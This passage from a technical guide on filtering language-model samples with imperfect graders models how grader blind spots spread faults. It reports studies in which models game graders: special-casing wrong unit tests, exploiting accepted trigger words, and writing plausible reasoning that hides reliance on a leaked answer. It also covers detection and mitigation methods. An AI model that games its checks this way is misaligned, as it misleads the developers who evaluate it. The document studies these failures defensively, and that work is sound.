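The strict threshold discards 955 correct samples, but if the gain is proportional to precision and training on a perfect set would add 7.4 points, the strict set adds about 7.1 and the middle set 4.9. Those extra 2.2 points require 3,930 more draws. Drawing that many more samples at the middle threshold would leave the precision at 0.66.

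The developer should therefore tighten the acceptance rule before drawing more samples per problem, provided the budget can still fill the training set. Sometimes this requires no extra grading per sample. For example, the same test run shows whether a program passes half its tests or all of them. Zhou and colleagues compared the two changes on APPS with 900 programs per set. Raising the number of draws per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points under the all-tests rule. Under the rule that accepted only partly correct programs, it added 0.31 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The all-tests rule with 8 draws also beat the partial rule with 32 draws by 1.78 points.

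If the stricter rule leaves some problems without a correct kept sample, the developer needs more draws. Multiplying the draws per prompt by the old TPR divided by the new one keeps coverage roughly the same. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one requires 1.8 times as many draws. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, eight draws give a 31% chance of a correct kept sample at the middle threshold and 18% at the strict one. About 15 draws at the strict threshold bring the chance back to 31%.

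If the budget cannot cover the extra draws, a smaller set is usually better than one filled with doubtful samples. In the game experiment, training on only 8 of the 67 clean projects still produced about half of the first round's gain. Copies of correct samples can replace the missing ones, as they did on APPS, but they carry some risk. When Zhou and colleagues added 67 duplicates of the reference game projects, the clean-launch rate fell from 8.8% to 5.6%.

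A looser rule makes sense only if most of the samples it adds are correct, or if it restores problems that a faulty test had removed. Judging the first condition requires the precision of the added samples, not of the whole set. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one raises the TPR by 0.08 and the FPR by 0.30. This adds correct samples equal to 0.3 × 0.08 = 2.4% of all draws and wrong samples equal to 0.7 × 0.30 = 21%, so only about one in ten added samples is correct. The developer can check the real figure by collecting trusted labels for samples that fall between the two thresholds, and should separately label samples from problems on which the strict rule accepts nothing. If some of the samples from those problems are correct, the best remedy is to repair the tests. If that is impractical, the developer can relax the rule for those problems and keep the strict threshold for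 the rest.

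## Finding the grader's blind spots

The grader's systematic errors make some faults more common in the kept set than in the model's samples. A developer can calculate how much more common a known fault becomes in a round of filtering, and can use the same calculation to help find unnoticed faults.

### How a feature grows in one round

Take any feature that a sample either has or lacks, such as a phrase, a function call or a type of mistake. Let s be its share of all samples, Z_F the pass rate of the samples that have it, and Z the overall pass rate. Samples that have the feature and pass make up s × Z_F of the total, and all passing samples make up Z, so

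share of the kept set = s × Z_F / Z.

The ratio Z_F/Z is the feature's enrichment. If a fault occurs in 1% of samples, the grader always accepts it and the overall pass rate Z is 10%, the fault makes up 10% of the kept set. At a pass rate of 42%, it would make up only 2.4%. Enrichment can never exceed 1/Z, so it can be largest on hard problems and under strict graders, where Z is low. Precision alone does not show this drawback of strictness. If a developer tightens every check except the one that misses the fault, the fault's share of the kept set rises.

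A grader's average error rate doesn't show whether its errors are concentrated on one kind of fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are correct, and 10 of the 900 wrong ones have a particular fault. Two graders each accept 90 correct samples and 10 wrong ones. The first grader's errors are random, while the 10 wrong samples the second accepts are exactly those with the fault.

| | Random errors | Blind spot |
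|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Precision of the kept set | 90% | 90% |
| Fault's share of all samples | 1% | 1% |
| Fault's expected share of the kept set | 0.1% | 10% |

The verdict table would have the same numbers for both graders, even though the second training set contains ninety times as much of the fault.

### What reinforcement learning does with a blind spot

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built known errors into an otherwise perfect grader and used it to train two models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so rejected samples also affected training. The table gives pass@1 on new problems, in per cent.

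| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 | plateau |
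| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends near the score it would have reached with a perfect grader. OLMo3-7B's score of 80.0 doesn't fit this description well. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. When the grader accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 100% after about 50 updates, so it accepted nearly every sample and left the model little to learn from. In a collapse, the model loses the ability it had at the start.

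The two trigger words led to different behavior. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly worked through the problem properly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code that was never run and put an arbitrary number in the answer box.

The grader's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than accepting the few that contained "python". In another test, Egashira's team narrowed the range of near misses the grader accepted to those on one side of the correct answer. This grader made fewer errors at first, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A blind spot's effect also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that blind spot had no effect on it.

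To find better predictors, Egashira and colleagues took three-token phrases from the untrained model's samples and used about 60 of them as triggers, one per training run. They measured each phrase's initial frequency and its "conditional advantage", the average weight that samples with the phrase would receive under a perfect grader. The conditional advantage is positive when those samples are correct more often than others for the same problem.

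| Trigger phrase | Initial share of samples | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common. "To the result" belongs to a normal solution, but "reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. Common phrases associated with bad work caused collapse, and phrases associated with good work caused plateaus. Rarer phrases associated with bad work died out during training. All the phrases had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment doesn't directly test a fault in 1% of samples.

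### What carries over to a filter

A feature that passes more often than average also becomes more common under filtered fine-tuning, because its enrichment is above 1. One round can multiply its share by at most 1/Z, whereas the reinforcement learning runs used fresh samples for each of up to 500 updates. The compounded growth depends on the number of rounds, which is chosen separately.

A plateau has a close equivalent. If the grader accepts everything, the filter removes nothing and the run becomes unfiltered self-imitation.

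The start of a collapse would be harder to notice with a filter, because accuracy can rise while the fault spreads. Suppose 20% of samples are correct, another 10% are wrong but contain "python", and the grader accepts only these two groups. The kept set is then 67% correct samples and 33% wrong samples containing "python". A model that reproduced the kept set would go from 20% to 67% accuracy, while its share of wrong samples containing "python" would go from 10% to 33%.

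The more reassuring reinforcement learning results do not carry over to fine-tuning on graded samples. "Let me verify" died out under DAPO, but with a base accuracy of 20%, a harmful phrase in 5.9% of samples would make up about a quarter of the kept set if the grader always accepted it. The models also stopped exploiting "python" when the grader accepted it only half the time, but in the example above, halving its pass rate would still let "python" grow from 10% of samples to 20% of the kept set.

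When a grader consistently rejects correct answers that share some feature, the error takes effect faster if the grader is used as a filter. In one run, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. A filter with that error would remove every correct English answer from the training set in the first round.

### Blind spots in answer checkers and unit tests

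Gupta and Joshi survey audits of the programs that developers use as graders. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms that the checker was meant to handle. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

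The share of correct answers a checker accepts also depends on the subject. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. If a developer's samples contained equal numbers of correct answers in both subjects, and the checker had a TPR of 90% in mathematics and 45% in science, science would make up only a third of the correct answers in the kept set. The developer would then train the model mostly on mathematics without intending to.

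Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The original tests of another set, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests also rejected some correct ones. Tests for realistic software repairs accept wrong programs too. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker that revised its attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. The attacker was deliberately searching for such patches, and a model's ordinary samples may include them much less often.

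A model does not always learn to exploit flaws in its tests. When a model trained by reinforcement learning on MBPP's tests, which let some wrong code pass, these errors raised its training reward by 8.4 points but changed its held-out accuracy by only 0.2. The amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 updates. This is plausibly because each weak test suite lets through a different bug, so the model has no common feature to learn. In contrast, a checker for logic puzzles compared only the predicted labels, so a model could pass any puzzle by listing the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. One trained model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

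These audits also weaken the case for keeping a prompt only when several of its samples pass, because that safeguard relies on the grader's errors being independent. One study measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight samples for the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of that.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A grader can grade every sample correctly and still leave some property of the samples unchecked. For example, a grader that checks only the final answer doesn't check the working.

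Lucky guesses are a large problem when a grader checks only the final answers to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of five-option questions by sound reasoning and guesses the rest. It guesses right on a fifth of the remaining 80%, so 36% of its answers are correct, and 16 of every 36 accepted samples (44%) contain reasoning that did not lead to the answer.

A model's written reasoning can also look sound when it is not. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics prompts that leaked the correct answer by presenting it as a problem ID. In one example, the model wrote plausible steps that led to the leaked answer, 6, but it answered 5 without the leak.

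Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one exposed cases where the model had relied on the leak. If the model still gave the correct answer, it had solved the problem, and if it no longer did, it had used the leak. A developer who suspects a shortcut can run the same kind of test by changing the cue and sampling again.

### Training on honest answers and getting a cheat

In 2025 researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat from samples that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. Code could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case specially, and the researchers counted any solution that did this as a hack.

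Researchers sampled solutions from a model under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They drew ten solutions per problem, chose honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 samples. They then fine-tuned the model on these samples with the hack-encouraging prompt deleted, and it hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A second copy, trained on honest samples with the prompt left in place, hacked less.

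The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the honest samples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. The enrichment formula can describe this if the developer compares a feature's share of the kept set with its share of what the model would write under the training prompt. If the model discusses the tests in 50% of its samples with the hack-encouraging prompt and in 10% without it, training pushes the share from 10% towards 50%, even if such reasoning doesn't affect the grader's scores.

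One of several objections from readers was that the language model judge that removed the hacks might have missed some. The researchers replied that they had read many of the 146 samples themselves, searched for suspicious words, and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, where identifying a hack required no judgement.

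A second objection was that the filter might have removed the problems that invite hacking, leaving only those on which a model can talk about hacking without doing it. The researchers replied that they had drawn ten solutions per problem, which usually let them keep an honest one even when the problem invited hacking. This reduces the selection bias but doesn't rule it out, because choosing among ten solutions still favours some kinds of reasoning.

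A third reader challenged the claim that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The ordinary run kept the hack-encouraging prompt in its training data, so that model could have learned to hack only when told to. The criticism is sound, but it does not affect the comparison with the model before training.

Others found the result unsurprising, since developers already use a similar method to build the effect of a good prompt into a model. The researchers agreed that the methods were similar but said they had not expected the effect to outweigh a training set in which every answer was honest. They also agreed that training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable test of the explanation, but they had not run it.

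The effect also depends on the model. The same samples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. A developer who samples under one prompt and trains under another should therefore check what the first prompt added to the samples, including anything the grader does not score.

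### Traits that no reader can see

A careful reader could find the suspicious reasoning in the hacking experiment, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, passes on traits that are invisible in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "teacher" model that is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes any output containing anything other than numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

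Cloud and colleagues found that this works when both models start from the same weights, and explained why with a theorem. Under suitable conditions, a training step on the teacher's output moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher in general, whatever the output is about. Tang, Anand and Paulo later qualified the same-weights condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained many small students on number lists and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control.

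| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is much stronger with them. A model that trains on its own samples meets the condition exactly. But if nothing changes between sampling and training, the teacher and student have the same traits and there is nothing to pass on. They differ if the developer samples under a special prompt, as in the hacking experiment, or samples from a fine-tuned copy and restarts the next round from the original weights, as Singh and colleagues did.

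The hacking researchers concluded that their effect could not be entirely subliminal, because GPT-4o-mini's samples also affected the other OpenAI models. They allowed that a subliminal part might explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself. Tang's results somewhat weaken the first argument, since traits can sometimes pass between different models.

It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student chose wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it chose them 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 12.9% of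 the time without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a Pythia model with all weights trained, so training all the weights does not reliably prevent it. Most of these experiments concern animal preferences in small models, and none measures what happens in an ordinary filtered run.

Reading individual samples cannot expose such a trait. In Pythia, Tang's group replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, so that much of the signal was in the frequencies across the whole set. In OLMo models the figure was 5% to 36%, so most of the signal was elsewhere. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced much of the effect to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding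 those positions from training mostly removed the effect, but finding them requires knowing which trait to compare.

### A feature-by-feature search

Before training, a developer can search for blind spots that involve visible features, starting by listing features that a program can detect in every sample. For code, these might include the length, the functions it calls, whether it catches all errors and whether it edits a test file. For mathematics, they might include the answer's format, the language and particular phrases. The list can be long because counting them takes little compute. Egashira's team built theirs automatically from 10,240 samples, 16 for each of 640 problems, and found 510 phrases that each occurred in 5% to 15% of the samples.

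The next step is to calculate each feature's share of all samples and of the kept set. This requires no trusted labels, but growth alone does not reveal an error. If a is the accuracy of the samples with the feature, and TPR_F and FPR_F are the grader's rates on those samples, then

Z_F = a × TPR_F + (1 − a) × FPR_F.

A feature can therefore become more common because it appears more often in correct work, because the grader passes correct work more often when the feature is present, or because the grader passes wrong work that has it. To separate these causes, the developer takes samples known to be wrong and compares the pass rates of those with and without the feature. The numbers below are for an imaginary set of programs with an overall pass rate of 20% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

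| Feature | Share of all samples | Pass rate | Share of kept set | Enrichment | Pass rate if known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on every step | 40% | 22% | 44% | 1.1 | 5% |
| Handles empty input | 15% | 36% | 27% | 1.8 | 4% |
| Catches all errors and returns 0 | 3% | 50% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 45% |
| Runs for more than two seconds | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0.2 | 1% |

Programs that handle empty input gained share because they are more often correct. Programs that catch all errors and return 0 also gained share, but because the grader accepts almost half of the wrong ones, probably because many tests expect 0. Slow programs lost share, and the developer should check whether a time limit is rejecting slow programs known to be correct.

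Known wrong samples can come from trusted labels, whose number depends on how rare the feature is, or from a stronger grader, such as a longer set of tests. The MBPP audit is a reason to check some of the stronger grader's verdicts by hand. Developers can also make wrong samples themselves, for instance by changing the last number of a correct solution. This takes less work, but it tests the grader only on the faults they thought to insert.

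Pooling all accepted samples overrepresents easy prompts, so any feature common on those prompts will become more frequent and can raise a false alarm. Comparing samples for the same prompt, as Egashira's conditional advantage does, removes this effect. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to 510 phrases, will also flag about five harmless ones by chance. To guard against this, the developer can search one half of the samples and confirm the findings on the other half.

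The last step is to read the accepted samples that contain the features that grew most. This may reveal a fault that was not on the list, such as a phrase that turns out to mark copied answers. The developer should then add it to the list and count again. After training, the developer can repeat the counts on new samples from the filtered model and its matched control to see which features the filter changed.

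### Repairing the grader or filtering by gradient

When a search finds a fault that a program can detect, the simplest remedy is to reject the samples that have it. In the Countdown-Code experiment, Khalifa and colleagues could check the arithmetic directly as well as run the test that models could rewrite. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering on the true result removed the inherited cheating. They also describe an audit of MBPP that used 16 samples per task to find leaky tests. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances.

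Some faults have no such rule, including plausible working that relies on a leaked answer without showing it. For these, Wang and colleagues developed GRIFT, short for "gradient fingerprint". It is based on the idea that samples that exploit a shortcut push the weights in a different direction from samples that solve the problem, even if the texts look similar.

For each accepted sample, GRIFT computes the gradient for small add-on weights in five layers, compresses it by random projection and scales it to a standard length. A clustering algorithm divides these fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer (a strong language model in the experiments) then reads the 16 samples nearest the centre of each group and decides which group represents cheating. The developer keeps the samples that lie closer to the honest group.

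The team first trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a shortcut and stopped before cheating became dominant. They then sampled from these models, kept the correct answers, filtered them in different ways and fine-tuned on what remained, so the remedy is itself reward-filtered fine-tuning. TRACE, an existing detector, cuts off the model's working at different points and makes the model answer, since a model that can answer very early has probably used a shortcut. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For mathematics and code, an answer counted only if it stayed correct when the prompt contained a wrong hint.

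| Method | Mathematics | Code | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| More reinforcement learning with the shortcut | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on randomly chosen correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Trained on prompts without the shortcut | 48.4 | 36.5 | |

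Random selection is the right control, and GRIFT beat it by 5 to 7 points on each task. On code, fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers made the model worse. Of the mathematics samples that GRIFT kept, 88% passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE. However, the GRIFT models still scored far below those that had never been exposed to the shortcut.

GRIFT suits shortcuts that a substantial share of the samples already use, but it is probably unsuitable for rare faults. Its detection got worse once more than 90% of samples were cheating, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. A fault in only 1% of samples would also make the true groups very uneven, and the algorithm might then split the samples by some unrelated difference.

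### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

Recontextualization changes the prompts and leaves the grader as it is. The developer samples under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, then trains on those samples as if they had answered a prompt that permits it. This reverses the hacking experiment, which sampled under the more permissive prompt. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that the method reduced learned misbehaviour in four settings: chat answers tailored to the evaluation criteria, code that special-cased wrong tests, code that overwrote the evaluation function, and flattery.

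An example with invented numbers shows why sampling under a discouraging prompt and training under a permissive one can work with a flawed grader. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of samples under a neutral prompt, the grader always accepts the cheating, and 20% of all samples pass. Cheating then makes up 25% of the kept samples. If a discouraging prompt cuts cheating to 2% at the same pass rate, cheating makes up 10% of the kept samples. Suppose the model would cheat in 30% of samples under the permissive prompt used for training. Fine-tuning then pushes that share down towards 10%, even though filtering raised the share of cheating in the training data from 2% to 10%.

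A related method, inoculation prompting, also trains under a prompt that asks for the misbehaviour, but it doesn't require samples drawn under a prompt that discourages it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests the method on Qwen 2 7B with code solutions that all passed the visible test but failed others. When instructions to cheat were added during training, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same data without those instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

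Those solutions came from a prepared dataset rather than the model's own filtered samples, and results in reinforcement learning are weaker. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method gave only partial protection in reinforcement learning, and another study that attributes part of its benefit to training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content. If a model ties its behaviour to the training prompt, it may cheat again whenever a user writes something similar. A developer who uses either method should measure cheating under neutral, discouraging and permissive prompts, and compare each result with a run trained on the same samples under their original prompt.

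## Deciding how many rounds to run

A second round of filtering starts from a model that has already learned from the grader's first-round grades, including the wrong ones. The mistakes the grader catches become rare first, so the mistakes left for each new round are ones it is worse at catching. Early rounds can therefore improve a model while later rounds of the same procedure make it worse.

### Repeating the odds calculation

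If fine-tuning reproduces the kept set exactly, the precision of one round becomes the base accuracy of the next. When the grader's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a correct sample by TPR/FPR, so

odds after t rounds = p/(1 − p) × (TPR/FPR)ᵗ.

On prompts with a base accuracy of 5% and a ratio of 4.5, accuracy would rise to 19%, 52%, 83% and 96% over four rounds.

A fault can grow in the same way. Suppose 1% of samples have the fault and always pass, while all other samples pass at a constant rate of 9.1%. Each round multiplies the fault's odds by 1/0.091, or about 11, so its share rises from 1% to 10% after one round, 55% after two and 93% after three.

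Both examples follow from one formula. If the grader accepts answer y with probability a(y), after t rounds the model's probability of y is proportional to p(y) × a(y)ᵗ. The answers with the highest acceptance probability eventually displace all the others, whether or not they are correct. In the next table, correct samples pass 60% of the time, samples with a particular fault always pass, and other wrong samples pass 10% of the time.

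| Rounds completed | Correct | Wrong, with the fault | Other wrong | Pass rate of new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 4% | 27% | 48% |
| 2 | 86% | 8% | 6% | 60% |
| 3 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 65% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 72% |
| 7 | 46% | 54% | 0% | 82% |

Accuracy peaks after two rounds, but the pass rate keeps rising. It must rise because the next pass rate equals Z + Var(a)/Z, where Z is the current pass rate and Var(a) is the variance of the acceptance probability across samples. Correctness does not appear in that formula, but it does affect the next accuracy, which equals the current accuracy times TPR/Z. Another round therefore improves accuracy only while the grader's acceptance rate for correct samples (TPR) is higher than its acceptance rate for all samples (Z).

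In this example, the grader's false positive rate rises from 11% to 21%, 63% and then 94% over three rounds. Its rules don't change, but the rate rises because the wrong samples that remain are mostly the ones it accepts. A developer who measured the rate once and reused it would predict 98% accuracy after three rounds, when the actual accuracy is 86%.

Real runs differ from this calculation in several ways. If a(y) is always 1 or 0, as it usually is for unit tests, raising it to a power changes nothing, so rounds after the first would have no effect if the first fitted the kept samples exactly. Later rounds with unit tests can still help because fine-tuning fits those samples imperfectly and because training on some prompts improves answers to others. The pass rates of correct and faulty samples can also change as the model's style changes. Many developers also mix original data into each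 round, which slows or limits the growth of whatever the grader passes most often.

### Why early rounds help in linear regression

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear regression, which estimates numerical weights from noisy data. In the simplest case, there is only one number to estimate. Suppose its true value is 10, the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and a few real measurements give an estimate of 9.6.

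The model generates new measurements around 9.6. The grader accepts those within a fixed distance of its own slightly wrong centre, 10.2. It rejects more low measurements than high ones, so the average of the accepted measurements is higher than 9.6. This average becomes the next estimate. The table assumes unlimited samples in every round.

| Round | Grader accepts within 2 of its centre | Grader accepts within 1 of its centre |
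|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 10.03 |
| 2 | 9.86 | 10.15 |
| 3 | 9.94 | 10.19 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.20 |
| Limit | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The estimate is most accurate after one round with the strict grader and after four with the lenient one. In both cases it then moves away from the true value and ends at 10.2, the centre of both graders. Strictness affects only how fast the estimate gets there.

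Early rounds help by reducing variance. Different small sets of real measurements would give different first estimates, and filtering pulls them all towards the grader's centre. If that centre were exactly right, one round would cut the expected squared error by about 40% with the lenient grader and over 90% with the strict one. If the centre is wrong, filtering also adds bias, but it still helps as long as the reduction in variance is larger than the added bias. After many rounds, only the bias is left.

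A stricter grader leaves the limit unchanged only if it narrows its range evenly on both sides, but tightening a real grader may also move the centre of that range. The grader must also reject both values that are too high and values that are too low. Yi and colleagues prove that with an upper cutoff and no lower one, the estimates eventually fall below any given value. Similarly, a text grader that penalises long answers but never short ones could push a model towards ever shorter answers.

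### Forty rounds of digits and fifteen of summaries

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 real handwritten digits. The grader was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version was trained on 60,000 real images. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the grader rated most realistic, and trained the generator on those. Selecting separately for each digit kept easy digits from filling the training set.

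FID, the distance from real images, fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The best filtered model reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images got much worse. When the grader was trained on fewer real images, FID improved less, levelled off early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. The gains therefore came largely from what the grader had learned from real images that the generator had never seen.

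In a separate 50-round run, the researchers also tracked the negative ELBO, a loss based on how well the model accounts for held-out real images. It improved until about rounds 10 to 15 and then worsened, even though FID kept improving. The negative ELBO ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. Generating more images per round sped up the early improvement but led to almost the same final value.

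The summarisation experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, fine-tuned on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles and then trained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Its score on new articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the score of a run without this filter fluctuated around its starting value.

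This is weaker evidence about imperfect graders. The grader had access to the human summaries, and the test used the same word-overlap score, so a bias in that score would not have lowered the test results. The model also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the filter mostly selected articles the model already summarised well rather than the best of several summaries for each article.

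### Rising reward and falling variety

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assume that people choose one of K generated samples, picking a sample with reward r with probability proportional to eʳ. When K is very large and fitting is exact, each round multiplies the model's probability of a sample by eʳ and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by eᵗʳ, up to rescaling. The resulting distribution solves the regularised reinforcement learning problem from the earlier section on acceptance rules, with β = 1/t. Running more rounds is therefore like weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

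The average of eʳ provably rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only samples with the highest reward remain. This improvement depends on variety among the samples, which shrinks as the lower-reward samples disappear.

One test of this used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 chosen ones. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions also became more and more unequal, even though this reward doesn't single out any class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly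 equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) extend the same model to include choices made by malicious users, such as people hired by a competitor. Ordinary users' average reward still rises if their rewards are positively correlated with the malicious users' rewards. If the correlation is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, even with real data added.

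Training can still succeed without the guarantee. Suppose ordinary users weight good answers over bad ones by 3 to 1 and malicious users do the reverse, with many samples to choose from. If malicious users make fewer than a quarter of the choices, the share of good answers still rises to 100%. If they make 30% of the choices and half the answers are good at the start, the share of good answers settles at 90%. A developer who combines several graders faces the same risk if one of them systematically prefers bad samples.

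### New ability or more reliable ability

Later rounds have a limited benefit if they only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but if they let it solve new problems, each round could supply new training examples for the next. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, at a large k. If the trained model scores higher than the original at small k but lower at large k, training has made it more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

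In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) ran this test with Qwen3-4B on short text-editing programs. The model wrote each program from two examples of the desired edit, and an exact interpreter checked it on those and on hidden examples. Programs that passed both checks became training data. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once, before self-training and after two rounds, on two sets of 200 tasks.

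| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

All four independent training runs ended below the starting model at 64 attempts. The average gain at eight attempts also shrank between the first and second rounds, from 7.2 points to 1.9 on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder tasks.

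Filtering with an exact checker cannot lower pass@k in the ideal calculation, since every accepted answer becomes more probable. The loss in pass@k must therefore come from finite samples and shared weights. Suppose a model solves one task in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. The first task supplies most of the accepted samples, so training changes these rates to 60% and 0.5%. Average pass@8 rises from 49% to 52%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 64%.

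Strozzi describes ProRL, a reinforcement learning method, as the main counterexample. Long training on varied tasks reportedly raised pass@k at every k and enabled the model to solve some problems that the starting model never did. ProRL trains for thousands of steps and also learns from rejected samples, so its results do not show that a few more rounds of filtering would do the same. Strozzi also cautions that a small test can make a model seem unable to solve problems that it can solve. Several types of program had no successes in the first test only because it contained five or fewer tasks of each type, and the untrained model solved some of them in a larger test.

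Shrinking gains are weaker evidence than the crossover, because scores tend to rise more slowly as they approach a limit. Gains can also grow between rounds, as in the video-game experiment, where the second round added more than the first. The larger gain could have come from training on better projects produced by the improved model, without any new ability.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a poor grader. Gemma 3 4B solved logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, then graded its own answers. The researchers trained it on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. They used direct preference optimization, so rejected answers also affected the result.

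| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-graded round | 40.7% |
| Two self-graded rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-graded rounds | 44.1% |
| One round graded with the true answers | 46.6% |
| Two self-graded rounds, then one with the true answers | 52.6% |

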